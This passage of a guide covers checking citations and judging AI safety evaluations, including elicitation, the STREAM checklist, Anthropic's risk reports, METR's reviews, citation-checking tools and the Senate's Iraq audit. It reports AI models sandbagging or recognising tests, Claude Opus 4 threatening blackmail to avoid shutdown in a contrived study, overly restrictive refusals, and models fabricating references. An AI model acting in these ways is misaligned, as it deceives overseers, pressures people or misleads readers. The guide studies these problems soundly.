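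The Meta example is the easiest to misuse. The rise to 100% was on only one set of tests, and Stein-Perlman writes that Meta's model didn't have dangerous hacking capabilities. Meta's conclusion was right, but the low scores it relied on didn't support it. Anyone who cites the example to show that Meta released a dangerous model contradicts its source.

Stein-Perlman calls his elicitation examples "cherry-picked", because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. They show that a score can be far too low, but not how often this happens. A writer who takes the numbers from his post should credit him or, better, cite the original reports.

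Newer models may also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on tests. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test could sandbag, perhaps to improve its chances of release. Giving the model more attempts and better tools would not fix this, so a low score from a model that can recognise tests is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from one that can't.

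### The STREAM comparison

STREAM is a checklist of what developers should report about their chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how testers built and graded the test, how testers elicited the model's capabilities, the model's performance, the performance of humans or another baseline, and how the developer interpreted the results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by software, so counting each pair once leaves 23.

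In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and then all three discussed the differences. They also invited the companies to object before settling the scores.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its test with long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Between them, the three companies at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each could have improved its report considerably by copying the others.

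No company met the remaining seven. One is for developers to state concretely what evidence would have changed their conclusion, which is close to the threshold in the fourth step above. Two others are to give full details of elicitation and to provide a sample question. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers can't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or complex plans.

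The comparison also shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

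All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements. They chose three companies that already published more than most, so the industry as a whole was probably less open. They left out uplift trials and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, although developers may rely heavily on both. Like the audit cards in the previous section, STREAM measures how much a developer discloses, so a report on a dangerous model could meet every criterion.

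The checklist lists the sample question as criterion 1.iii, but Reed and colleagues also call it 1.i and 1.ii, so anyone citing a single criterion should quote its wording.

### What changed by 2026

At least one developer later set out its argument much more fully. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, supports its assessment of misalignment with eight numbered claims and a list of ways the argument could fail. Misalignment here means that a model has goals or tendencies its developer did not intend. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the report is 186 pages long and credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information that it did not have to publish.

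Numbered claims let a reader check each step separately. Claim 3, for example, is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without Anthropic knowing. It is supported by four narrower claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger wording depends on combining all four.

That is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are independent. If each line cut the odds of the misalignment by a factor of three, four independent lines would cut them by a factor of 81. If all four depended on one mistaken assumption, they would provide little more evidence than a single line. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several lines at once.

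The same report still has a problem with thresholds, because it announces updated ones for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The changes may be well justified, but a safety claim needs thresholds that are fixed beforehand and don't change between reports. Readers should check whether the models would have crossed the old thresholds.

The risk report covers models as of 15 July, so it can't support a claim about Claude Opus 5.5, which came out later. Opus 5.5 has a separate system card, which includes an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's AI was improving. According to thezvi, that estimate was at least 1.5 times. Publishing a number is better than publishing only a verdict, but this number is a lower bound, and Anthropic would need an upper bound to show that the speed-up was below a dangerous level. Six weeks later, METR estimated a speed-up of about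 two times, which is consistent with "at least 1.5" and much more worrying.

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench when tested without safeguards, so OpenAI could no longer rely on low hacking scores to argue that its model was safe. No threshold would make a perfect score reassuring. The case for releasing such a model has to rest on its safeguards, so readers of the system card should check how hard testers tried to get past them and how often they succeeded.

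David Robinson, the lead writer of Astra's system card, later resigned from OpenAI. In a statement thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson writes that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". This doesn't show that anything in the card is false. Thezvi thinks the card is full of warnings "for those with ears to hear". If thezvi is right, OpenAI disclosed worrying results, and the weak point is its reasoning from those results to the decision to release the model.

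### METR's reviews of Anthropic's argument

A reader who can't judge a 186-page argument can look for an outside review of it. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call this review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic later gave some METR staff. When METR (2026) earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it also used its own measurements of the model.

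Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they kept all their conclusions. After feedback from Anthropic, they made small wording changes and improved a point of methodology.

The veto still matters because readers never see a review that a developer blocks. If Anthropic had vetoed every unfavourable review, only favourable ones would have been published, and each could truthfully state that nothing had been removed. METR's published criticism of Anthropic makes this unlikely here, but a citer should mention the veto, since "no redactions" could otherwise suggest that Anthropic had no control over publication.

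According to a heading in Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and questioned its methodology but affirmed its conclusion that the risk is low. On this summary, it would be wrong to write either that METR endorsed the report or that METR rejected it.

Two other METR reviews of Anthropic are easy to confuse with this one. In May, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February report's claim that the risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. In November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the same topic in the August report.

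| Review | Subject | Is the risk low? | Is the argument sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Anthropic had not adequately supported this | No |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Yes, in thezvi's summary | METR questioned the methodology |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Yes | METR thought the models might already have crossed a threshold |

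In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it "plausible" that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a developer sets an early warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. The sentence "METR found that Anthropic's models had crossed a danger threshold" would be wrong because METR found only that a crossing was plausible, and the threshold was an early warning rather than a danger level.

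The misalignment argument relies partly on alignment assessments, in which testers look for signs of unwanted goals. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, recommends that Anthropic and other developers fix the problems with these assessments or acknowledge them more clearly. The writer is unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned model a year from now. METR's agreement that the risk was low in mid-2026 therefore shouldn't be applied to later models.

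### Anthropic's advice on building safety tests

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for safety evaluations. In a passage quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company says "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

Its advice mostly concerns whether a test measures the right thing. Developers often report how many harmful requests a model refuses, but a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on that measure while leaving people in crisis without help. Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests. The company has this problem itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits in a statement reproduced by thezvi that biologists joke about how restrictive its safeguards are.

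Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually. A model might refuse the first message and comply by the fifth. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the same weakness in single-prompt tests. A citer who finds a refusal rate in a system card should therefore check whether it comes from single prompts or whole conversations.

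Three recommendations would directly help outsiders: that developers check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and document the test set-up so that others can repeat it. Documenting the set-up would supply some of the elicitation details that Reed and colleagues found missing.

Anthropic sensibly tells developers to define what they want to measure before testing. According to Ryan, it doesn't also recommend deciding beforehand which score would count against the model, even though none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored had stated concretely what evidence would change its conclusion.

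### The developers' case

Developers have two serious replies to these criticisms. The first is that no single threshold can replace judgement. A model might answer written questions better than an expert but give a novice useless practical advice, so a rigid threshold on the written test would class a harmless model as dangerous. A high threshold on another test might miss a danger nobody had foreseen. According to Business Standard, OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, and Google combines them with specialist red-teaming. Thezvi reports that Amodei similarly defends the changes to Anthropic's safety policy as necessary for flexibility.

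Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together. They ask developers to describe publicly, in advance, the kind of results that would point to a much higher risk. This would be less strict than a binding threshold, because a developer could depart from the description and explain why. OpenAI already uses "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests, so the remaining step is to explain how the results combine.

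The need for judgement explains why developers don't commit to one decisive number, but not why they give readers no idea of what would change their minds. If a developer never says what would, every possible score is compatible with its conclusion, and the tests add nothing that an outsider can check. Thezvi makes a related point in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that a policy based on flexibility and strong arguments, which the company can change at any time, comes down to trust.

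The other reply is that some details are dangerous to publish. A sample question about making a pathogen could help someone make one, and a full account of elicitation could help attackers get more out of a model. Anthropic (2025) gave the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for redacting its pilot report on sabotage.

This reply applies much better to sample questions and elicitation methods than to the rest, since a threshold, a margin of error or an expert's score gives an attacker almost no help. There are partial solutions even for the hazardous details. OpenAI once published a sample question with the sensitive parts removed, and STREAM gives credit for details withheld on security grounds if an outside party confirms them. Anthropic showed METR and an internal review team all the text it had redacted from the pilot report and asked both whether the redactions were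 appropriate.

According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by someone who worked on that report, both groups disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low. Readers still have to trust the reviewers, as they do with METR's heavily redacted assessment from November. But the reviewers have seen the evidence and don't sell the model, so trusting them is better than relying on the developer's word alone.

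Stein-Perlman thinks explaining how results lead to conclusions "should be easy", whereas better elicitation and outside accountability take more effort. A missing explanation is therefore harder to excuse than a small number of test runs.

### When a test seems to show danger

People who want to warn about AI can skip the same steps. In May 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave AI models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the AI down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The story made headlines and came up in Congress, but according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most coverage did not stress that the researchers had repeatedly tried to elicit blackmail.

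Aengus Lynch, who led the study, told Transformer that if the model tried to email the chief executive instead, the researchers added to the prompt that he was on a plane. They kept closing off alternatives in this way. Lynch defends the study as a deliberately shocking demonstration of what the risks look like.

It does show that the model could blackmail someone in at least one situation, but not how often models would do so in ordinary use, because the researchers removed the options that a model would ordinarily have. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute criticised many such studies for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and exaggerating their results. Some commentators then read too much into the criticism. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, took it to show that the tests were designed to grab headlines. But neither a badly controlled test that finds dangerous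 behaviour nor a badly elicited test that finds none shows that a model is safe.

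## Using software and language models to check citations

All the checks described so far require someone to read the source, which is slow. Software can do part of the work. "Citation checking" can mean confirming that a reference exists and has the right title, authors and date, or judging whether the source supports the claim. Existing tools are much better at the first task than the second, and a high score on one is not evidence that a tool does well on the other.

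### How often models fabricate references

Language models fabricate references because they write them as they write any other text, by choosing likely words. References follow a rigid format, so a model can combine real researchers' names, a well-known conference and a plausible title into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 fields of computer science, then searched for the titles in bibliographic databases and on the web. Half of the roughly 332,000 references matched no publication. The researchers checked 400 of the unmatched references by hand and found that 392 were invalid.

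| Model | References that matched no publication |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (lowest of the 13) | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% |
| Hunyuan-A13B (highest) | 95% |

All 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so these rates may not apply to newer ones. Xu and colleagues also asked for 10 to 30 references at a time, whereas a writer usually wants one or two for a particular sentence. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, but the team reached the models through another company's service, which may not have turned on the developers' own search tools.

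The models did worst on recent work. Of the references they dated to 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025. This must be partly because the models' training ended before most of the 2025 papers appeared. People who write about AI risk cite mostly recent sources, so they should be especially wary of references that a model supplies from memory.

Xu and colleagues ran their software on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security, published from 2020 to 2025. It flagged 2,530 references, which sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking. They confirmed that 739 were invalid, in 604 papers, or 1.07% of those examined. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

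Of the 739 references, 136 cite real works but get the details wrong. Sixteen papers give the same wrong title for one real paper, probably because OpenReview's "cite" button supplies it. Nobody could trace the other 603 references, but that doesn't prove they were fabricated. Some may be internal documents that outsiders can't see, and untraceable references existed before chatbots. Others look like a language model's work, such as a 2023 article by "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the "Journal of Software Engineering", cited in a 2025 conference paper.

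### Why looking up a reference works better than asking a model

Xu and colleagues also tested whether models can spot invalid references, by giving each of the 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and asking whether each was valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, while guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Baidu's ERNIE did best, with 56%, but only because it rejected 94 of the 100 references, including 44 of the 50 genuine ones. The results table lists ERNIE's "precision" as 100%, but precision normally means the share of flagged references that are in fact invalid, which was 50 out of 94, or 53%.

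An average below 50% suggests that the references were unusually deceptive. The invalid ones came from published papers, so authors and reviewers had already missed them. The 38% is therefore a poor guide to how well models would check an ordinary reference list.

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports an easier test with newer models. The researchers took 982 real references, mostly to physics papers, and had a language model corrupt about two-thirds of them. The task was to sort the references into correct, real but with wrong details, and non-existent.

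| Method | Accuracy on 792 references |
|---|---|
| Asking GPT 5.4, without web search | 64.8% |
| Asking GPT 5.4, with web search | 73.7% |
| Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6, without web search | 70.1% |
| Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6, with web search | 81.6% |
| CiteCheck, which looks up each reference before a model compares it | 88.9% |

CiteCheck first splits a reference into its title, authors, year and identifiers. It then searches scholarly databases for the closest real publication, and searches the web if they return nothing suitable. A language model compares the reference with the record and scores the match from 0 to 10. CiteCheck classes a reference as correct if it scores at least 7.25, and as citing a work that doesn't exist if it scores below 1.25. Khajavi and colleagues chose these cut-offs using a separate set of references.

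Looking up the reference in a database helps because the model only has to compare two short texts, not remember whether a publication exists. The database can contain papers that appeared after the model's training, and a person can open the record and repeat the comparison. When people just ask a chatbot to search, they often can't tell whether it did. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that models didn't reliably carry out a verifiable search even when explicitly told to.

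A fabricated reference can link to a real but unrelated paper, so a working link doesn't prove that a reference is genuine. CiteCheck sends such cases to a second model for review. A person can check them by comparing the title in the reference with the title on the linked page.

Shi and colleagues built a similar system, also called CiteAudit, and tested it on naturally occurring errors in scholarly manuscripts. It caught 444 of 467 faulty references (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 correct ones (5%). The faulty references included those with wrong authors or dates as well as those to non-existent works. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, asked directly, caught 366 of the faulty references but wrongly flagged 1,379 correct ones, nearly half.

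On a second test set, with artificially altered references, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of 3,586 correct references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead did worse on this set, wrongly flagging 94% of the correct references, compared with 26% in the natural set. Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as strongly consistent, which is true of their own system but not of these two models. A false-alarm rate measured on one collection of references may therefore not hold for another. The CiteCheck and CiteAudit teams also tested their systems on sets they had built themselves, so other researchers should repeat the tests.

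Bibliographic databases are less useful for checking claims about AI risk because they omit many system cards, evaluation reports and blog posts. Of the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged, 490 were to websites, blogs and other non-academic sources, and another 1,301 were to genuine works that people found by searching harder. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a reference was fabricated, and it's worth looking on the publisher's own website. If the reference names a conference or a journal issue, the table of contents can show whether the paper appeared there. Xu and colleagues went through one conference's complete 2021 proceedings to confirm that a cited paper wasn't there.

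### How software judges whether a source supports a claim

A tool that checks whether a source supports a claim usually works in two stages. It searches the source for passages related to the claim, then uses a classifier (a model that assigns labels) to decide whether those passages support it. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds an earlier stage, called claim normalisation, in which a language model restates the claim.

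Suppose a policy brief states, "Governments have little time to prepare, because METR's researchers found that AI time horizons double about every seven months and that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so most office work will soon be automated." Both findings are in METR's 2025 paper. But software that searches the paper for the whole sentence may return passages about automation in general, or several about the doubling and none about the 80% horizon. The classifier may then mark the claim as an error because the paper doesn't discuss governments.

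He and colleagues' method rewrites the sentence in three steps:

1. Keep only what the source is supposed to support. The remarks about governments and office work are the writer's own, so they go.
2. Make the study the subject. "METR's researchers found" becomes "The study found", because models sometimes fail to recognise that the named authors wrote the paper in front of them.
3. Put the remaining findings in one sentence, joined by "and", so that the software looks for evidence of each.

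The resulting sentence is "The study found that AI time horizons double about every seven months and that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons." The software now has only two findings to search for.

Rewriting the sentence before checking it removes the part most likely to mislead, the claim that most office work will soon be automated, which the paper doesn't show. The software would then call the sentence accurate without having examined that claim, so whoever reads the verdict has to compare it with the original sentence.

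He and colleagues tested the method on citations from library and information science, using 18 classifiers. Their main measure is macro-F1. F1 combines the share of errors a tool finds and the share of its flags that are right into one score between 0 and 1. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all categories, so rare ones count as much as common ones. Every classifier improved, with the average rising from 0.44 to 0.56 for smaller models trained for the task and from 0.47 to 0.56 for general language models. They report these gains as "12%" and "10%", meaning percentage points. Relative to the starting scores, the gains are about 27% and 20%.

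Most of the improvement came from finding better passages. A language model found 64% of the sentences that human experts had marked as relevant when it searched with the restated claims, up from 50% with the original claims.

The same classifiers judged citations using passages found this way and passages chosen by people, and the smaller models averaged 0.55 with either set. The paper's abstract calls the results "statistically equivalent". This suggests that the software was about as good as people at finding passages. It doesn't show that software checks citations as well as people do, though a careless citer could report it that way. The classifiers still often misjudged the passages, and even the best fully automatic combination scored only 0.69, on a test set of 144 citations.

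### How well the judgements hold up

Scores also depend heavily on how clear the claims are. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on two collections in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*. The best model had a macro-F1 of 87% on the first collection, where each item paired a single clear claim with a paper's abstract. The second collection had 222 real citation sentences from Smith and Cumberledge's study of general science journals, and the best score on it was 53%.

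The 53% overstates how well the models catch errors, because they did best on correct citations. For citations that the source contradicted or only partly supported, the highest F1 was 29%. F1 lies between the share of errors a model catches and the share of its flags that are right, so at least one of those shares was below 30% for that model. The collection is small, and most of the models were small or from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, but a developer who advertises 87% should say which kind of claim the figure covers.

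Many of the mistakes came from treating an abstract as support for a claim because both were about the same topic. Before Huang and colleagues trained it for the task, one model accepted the claim that 90% of sudden infant deaths happen in babies under six months, although the abstract contained neither number. A trained model accepted the claim that Nigerians were the largest group of doctors from sub-Saharan Africa in the United States, although the abstract said only that their number had grown the most.

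In one comparison, giving a model the whole paper didn't improve its score, which was 35% with the full text and 38% with the abstract and ten selected sentences.

Checkers can also quote a source word for word and still misjudge it. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The tools had to record how each article used the term and copy a supporting quotation with its page number. A separate program then searched the article for each quotation.

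| | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations given | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Word for word in the article | 100 | 101 | 94 |
| Passing mentions misjudged as substantial, of 84 | 66 (79%) | 34 (40%) | 65 (77%) |

Codex and Claude Code made no wording errors in their quotations, and Codex also got every page number right. All three tools correctly identified the 18 articles that discuss the plume at length, but Codex also counted among them 79% of the articles that mention it only in passing. The tools were judged against an earlier review led by one of the researchers, and the line between a passing mention and a discussion is partly a matter of opinion, but that hardly explains an error rate of 79%.

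Language models' answers can also cite sources that don't fully support them. According to Al Kalbani and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked answers from seven language models and found that the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of them. Even with GPT-4o and web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The first figure counts whole answers, and the second counts statements. If each statement has a 30% chance of being unsupported and an answer contains four independent statements, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Wu and colleagues automated their check, so their figures include the checker's mistakes. GPT-4o is now an old model, but its results are still a reason to read the cited passage when a newer tool explains why a citation is sound.

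### False alarms

Most of an accurate checker's flags can still be wrong, because most citations are sound. Suppose 8% of 1,000 citations contain major errors, the rate in medical journals, and a checker catches 80% of those errors but wrongly flags 10% of the sound citations. The last two rates are assumptions.

```
citations with major errors:  1,000 × 8%  =  80
sound citations:              1,000 − 80  = 920

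errors caught:                   80 × 80% =  64
false alarms:                   920 × 10% =  92
total flags:                     64 + 92  = 156

flags that are right:            64 / 156 = 41%
errors missed:                   80 − 64  =  16
```

Most of this checker's flags are wrong, so a flag alone is not enough evidence to accuse a writer of an error. The checker still saves a lot of work, because someone who reads the 156 flagged sources finds 64 errors, whereas reading 156 sources at random would turn up about 12. The 844 citations without a flag still contain 16 errors, about one in 53.

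The same calculation works with published rates. CiteAudit and GPT-5.2 are useful examples because Shi and colleagues give the full counts. These rates are for faulty references, not unsupported claims, so the 8% in the first two rows below is only a stand-in. The last row uses the share of invalid references that Xu and colleagues found in published papers, about 34 in 100,000.

| Checker | References | Faulty | Flags | Flags that are right | Faults missed |
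|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 1,000 | 80 | 124 | 76 (62%) | 4 |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 1,000 | 80 | 502 | 63 (12%) | 17 |
| CiteAudit | 100,000 | 34 | 5,188 | 32 (0.6%) | 2 |

In Shi and colleagues' own test, 75% of CiteAudit's flags were right, because 14% of the references were faulty. If faults were as rare as in the last row, only 0.6% of its flags would be right. That figure is too low, since Xu and colleagues counted only references whose titles didn't match, and CiteAudit also looks for wrong authors and dates. But it shows that judging how likely a flag is to be right requires an estimate of how common faults are in the documents being checked.

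Xu and colleagues' software avoided this problem by flagging very little. It wrongly flagged only about one sound reference in 1,200, so 29% of its flags were right even though faults were so rare. The researchers checked 400 references that the software had passed and found no invalid ones, but a sample of that size can't rule out that up to about 0.7% of passed references were invalid, or some 16,000 among 2.2 million.

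Anyone choosing a checker should ask what share of errors it catches and what share of sound citations it wrongly flags. Overall accuracy can obscure both figures. If 8% of citations are wrong, a checker that approves everything is 92% accurate even though it catches no errors.

### A procedure that keeps a person in charge

The evidence favours giving software the searching and leaving the judgement to a person.

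1. Look up each reference in a bibliographic database or on the publisher's website, and compare the title, authors and date.
2. Download the source and give the tool the file. Tools can't read what they can't open. In a separate test by Al Kalbani and colleagues, Codex found 42 of the 102 articles without a university library login and 82 with one.
3. For each claim, ask the tool for the exact passage and its page or section. Tell it to answer "no passage found" if there isn't one, and don't accept a summary.
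4. Use ordinary text search, not a language model, to confirm that the passage is in the document. The search should ignore line breaks, hyphens and spacing, since these often change when software extracts text from a PDF. If the passage isn't on the page given, search the whole document.
5. Read the passage and the text around it, then decide whether it supports the writer's original sentence.

The fourth step catches invented and altered quotations, including small changes that a reader might overlook. NotebookLM changed the wording of seven of its 101 quotations without marking the changes. In a longer text about the same articles, it also attributed to one article a sentence from a referee's comment on the manuscript. Searching the article for the sentence quickly reveals such a mistake.

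He and colleagues estimate that running their whole system costs about 1.2 US cents per citation, mostly for reading the source. They recommend it for screening, with experts reviewing the claims it marks as major errors. The experts' time is the expensive part, so the number of false alarms matters.

The five steps don't catch every error. Many tools split a document into sentences before searching it, so they can miss scores in tables. Text extraction can also separate a number from its row and column headings. A search for "99.9%" in the ARC Prize results for GPT-6 Astra would confirm that the number is there, but not that it belongs to the harness with OpenAI's memory features. If the evidence is only in a chart, the tool may wrongly report that there is none. A person has to look at tables and figures on the page.

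The most serious gap is that a passage can match the claim exactly while a caveat elsewhere in the document, such as in a footnote or an appendix, limits it. A text search of the 2002 Estimate on Iraq would have found the words "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", but the Estimate set out the agencies' confidence in their judgements in a separate box. It helps to also ask the tool which passages limit or contradict the claim, and to confirm those passages in the same way. If the tool finds none, the person should still read the summary, the methods, the limitations and the notes to any table that the claim relies on.

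## Auditing a whole document, grading the findings and correcting errors

Even if software finds the right passages, someone still has to read them, and few people have time to do that for every citation in a long report. An auditor with limited time should first check every citation that the conclusion depends on, and then a random sample of the rest.

### Choosing which citations to check

An auditor can find the citations that matter most by writing the document's conclusion in one sentence, listing the claims that support it, and imagining each claim deleted in turn. If the conclusion would no longer follow without a claim, the auditor should check that claim's citation. When two claims support the same point, deleting either one may change little, but the conclusion would no longer follow without both, so the auditor should check both citations.

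Suppose a policy brief with 60 citations recommends that the government test AI models before release, because current models can help novices make weapons and developers' own tests can miss this. Six of the citations might support those two reasons, while the other 54 cover background, such as the history of AI companies. The recommendation would stand even if several of those 54 were wrong.

A random sample of the 54 citations gives a rough idea of how careful the writer was. An auditor can draw one by numbering the citations in the text, not the entries in the reference list, and choosing among them with a random number generator. Auditors who pick suspicious-looking claims will find more errors per hour, but they can't use the result to estimate how many errors remain.

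If 8% of citations contain major errors, as in medical journals, each citation picked has a 92% chance of containing none. The chance that a sample of 20 includes at least one major error is therefore:

```
1 − 0.92^20 = 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, or 81%
```

The table also uses the two ends of the range that Baethge and Jergas gave for a new study.

| Share of citations with major errors | Chance of finding at least one in 10 | In 20 | In 40 |
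|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 8% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 26% | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

In a short document, the chance of catching a major error is slightly higher than the formula gives, because the auditor never draws the same citation twice. If four of the brief's 54 background citations have major errors, a sample of 20 will include at least one of them 85% of the time, compared with 79% by the formula.

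An auditor who finds no major errors in 30 randomly chosen citations can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about 10%, because at a 10% rate a sample of 30 would still contain no errors about 4% of the time. For any sample without errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives this approximate limit. Since the medical average is 8%, the result doesn't show that the writer is more careful than the average medical author. The auditor can accurately report "no major errors in 30 randomly chosen citations", but not "the citations are sound".

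A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of a high error rate. Three major errors in 20 citations suggest a rate of 15%, but the 95% interval runs from 3% to 38%. The sample is more useful for deciding whether to check the rest. For instance, an auditor can decide beforehand to check all 54 citations if the sample contains one major error. Errors also tend to cluster, so an auditor who finds that a writer has misread one report has reason to check every other citation of that report.

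### The Senate's audit of officials' statements about Iraq

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated...* (2008) is a much larger audit. The committee compared what senior officials had told the public before the 2003 invasion with what the intelligence agencies had written at the time.

According to Crail, the committee concentrated on five major speeches. Three were President Bush's speeches to the United Nations and in Cincinnati and his 2003 State of the Union address. The other two were Vice President Dick Cheney's August 2002 speech to a veterans' organisation and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council. The committee also included other statements senior officials made between summer 2002 and March 2003. It compared them all with "hundreds" of finished intelligence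 documents from before 19 March 2003 and reached 16 conclusions.

The committee sorted the statements by subject. *Did We Get Lied Into War?* (Behreandt, 2008), an article in the conservative magazine The New American, lists eight subjects, including nuclear weapons, links to terrorism and the situation after the war. Before the committee's report was published, the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims* reported, relying on unnamed officials, that each section quoted up to 20 claims and then gave an overall verdict.

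The committee had no formal scale, but its verdicts fall into four grades.

| Grade | What an official said | The committee's conclusion on such statements |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiated | Bush, January 2003: "we know that Iraq, in the late 1990s, had several mobile biological weapons labs" | "substantiated by intelligence information" |
| Substantiated, but silent on disagreement or uncertainty | Cheney, August 2002: Saddam Hussein "has resumed his efforts to acquire nuclear weapons" | "generally substantiated", but did not convey "substantial disagreements" among the agencies |
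| Unsubstantiated | Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, 2002: of Iraq's weapons facilities, "a good many are underground and deeply buried" | The intelligence did not substantiate claims of underground facilities that airstrikes could not destroy |
| Contradicted | Bush, October 2002: Saddam Hussein "could provide one of his hidden weapons to terrorists" | "contradicted by available intelligence information" |

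A statement could be graded "substantiated" and still be false. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, determined that Iraq had produced no biological weapons after 1996, so the claim about mobile laboratories was wrong. The committee described such findings in its report but did not use them to grade the statements, because officials could not have known them in January 2003. A citation audit needs the same rule, because an accurate citation is still accurate if the cited claim is later refuted.

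The committee also did not judge why officials made unsupported statements. Its chairman, John D. Rockefeller, explained to the Senate on the day of publication that the task was to compare statements with intelligence and give "a narrow judgment" on whether the intelligence substantiated them (Rockefeller 2008, *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*). Intelligence documents can show that an official left out a dissent, but not whether the official did so on purpose, had forgotten it or never read that far.

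The grade "contradicted" is the most open to argument. The October 2002 Estimate assessed that Saddam Hussein was unwilling at that time to attack the United States with chemical or biological weapons. The committee's conclusion concerns statements that he was "prepared to" give such weapons to terrorists for attacks on the United States. But in the Cincinnati speech, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*, Bush said only that Saddam Hussein "could". Someone can be able to do something but unwilling to do it, so the Estimate did not strictly contradict that sentence. However, Bush was arguing for war, so his audience had good reason to hear a warning about what Saddam Hussein might do. An auditor could reasonably grade the sentence as silent on a caveat, which would still be a serious fault.

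One of the committee's conclusions doesn't fit neatly into any of the four grades. The intelligence substantiated statements that Iraq and al-Qaeda had been in contact, but the committee found that officials had "left the impression" that the contacts led to substantive cooperation. Each sentence of a speech could pass a check even though the speech as a whole was misleading. Auditors therefore need a place to record what a passage implies as well as what it states.

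### How people misreported the audit

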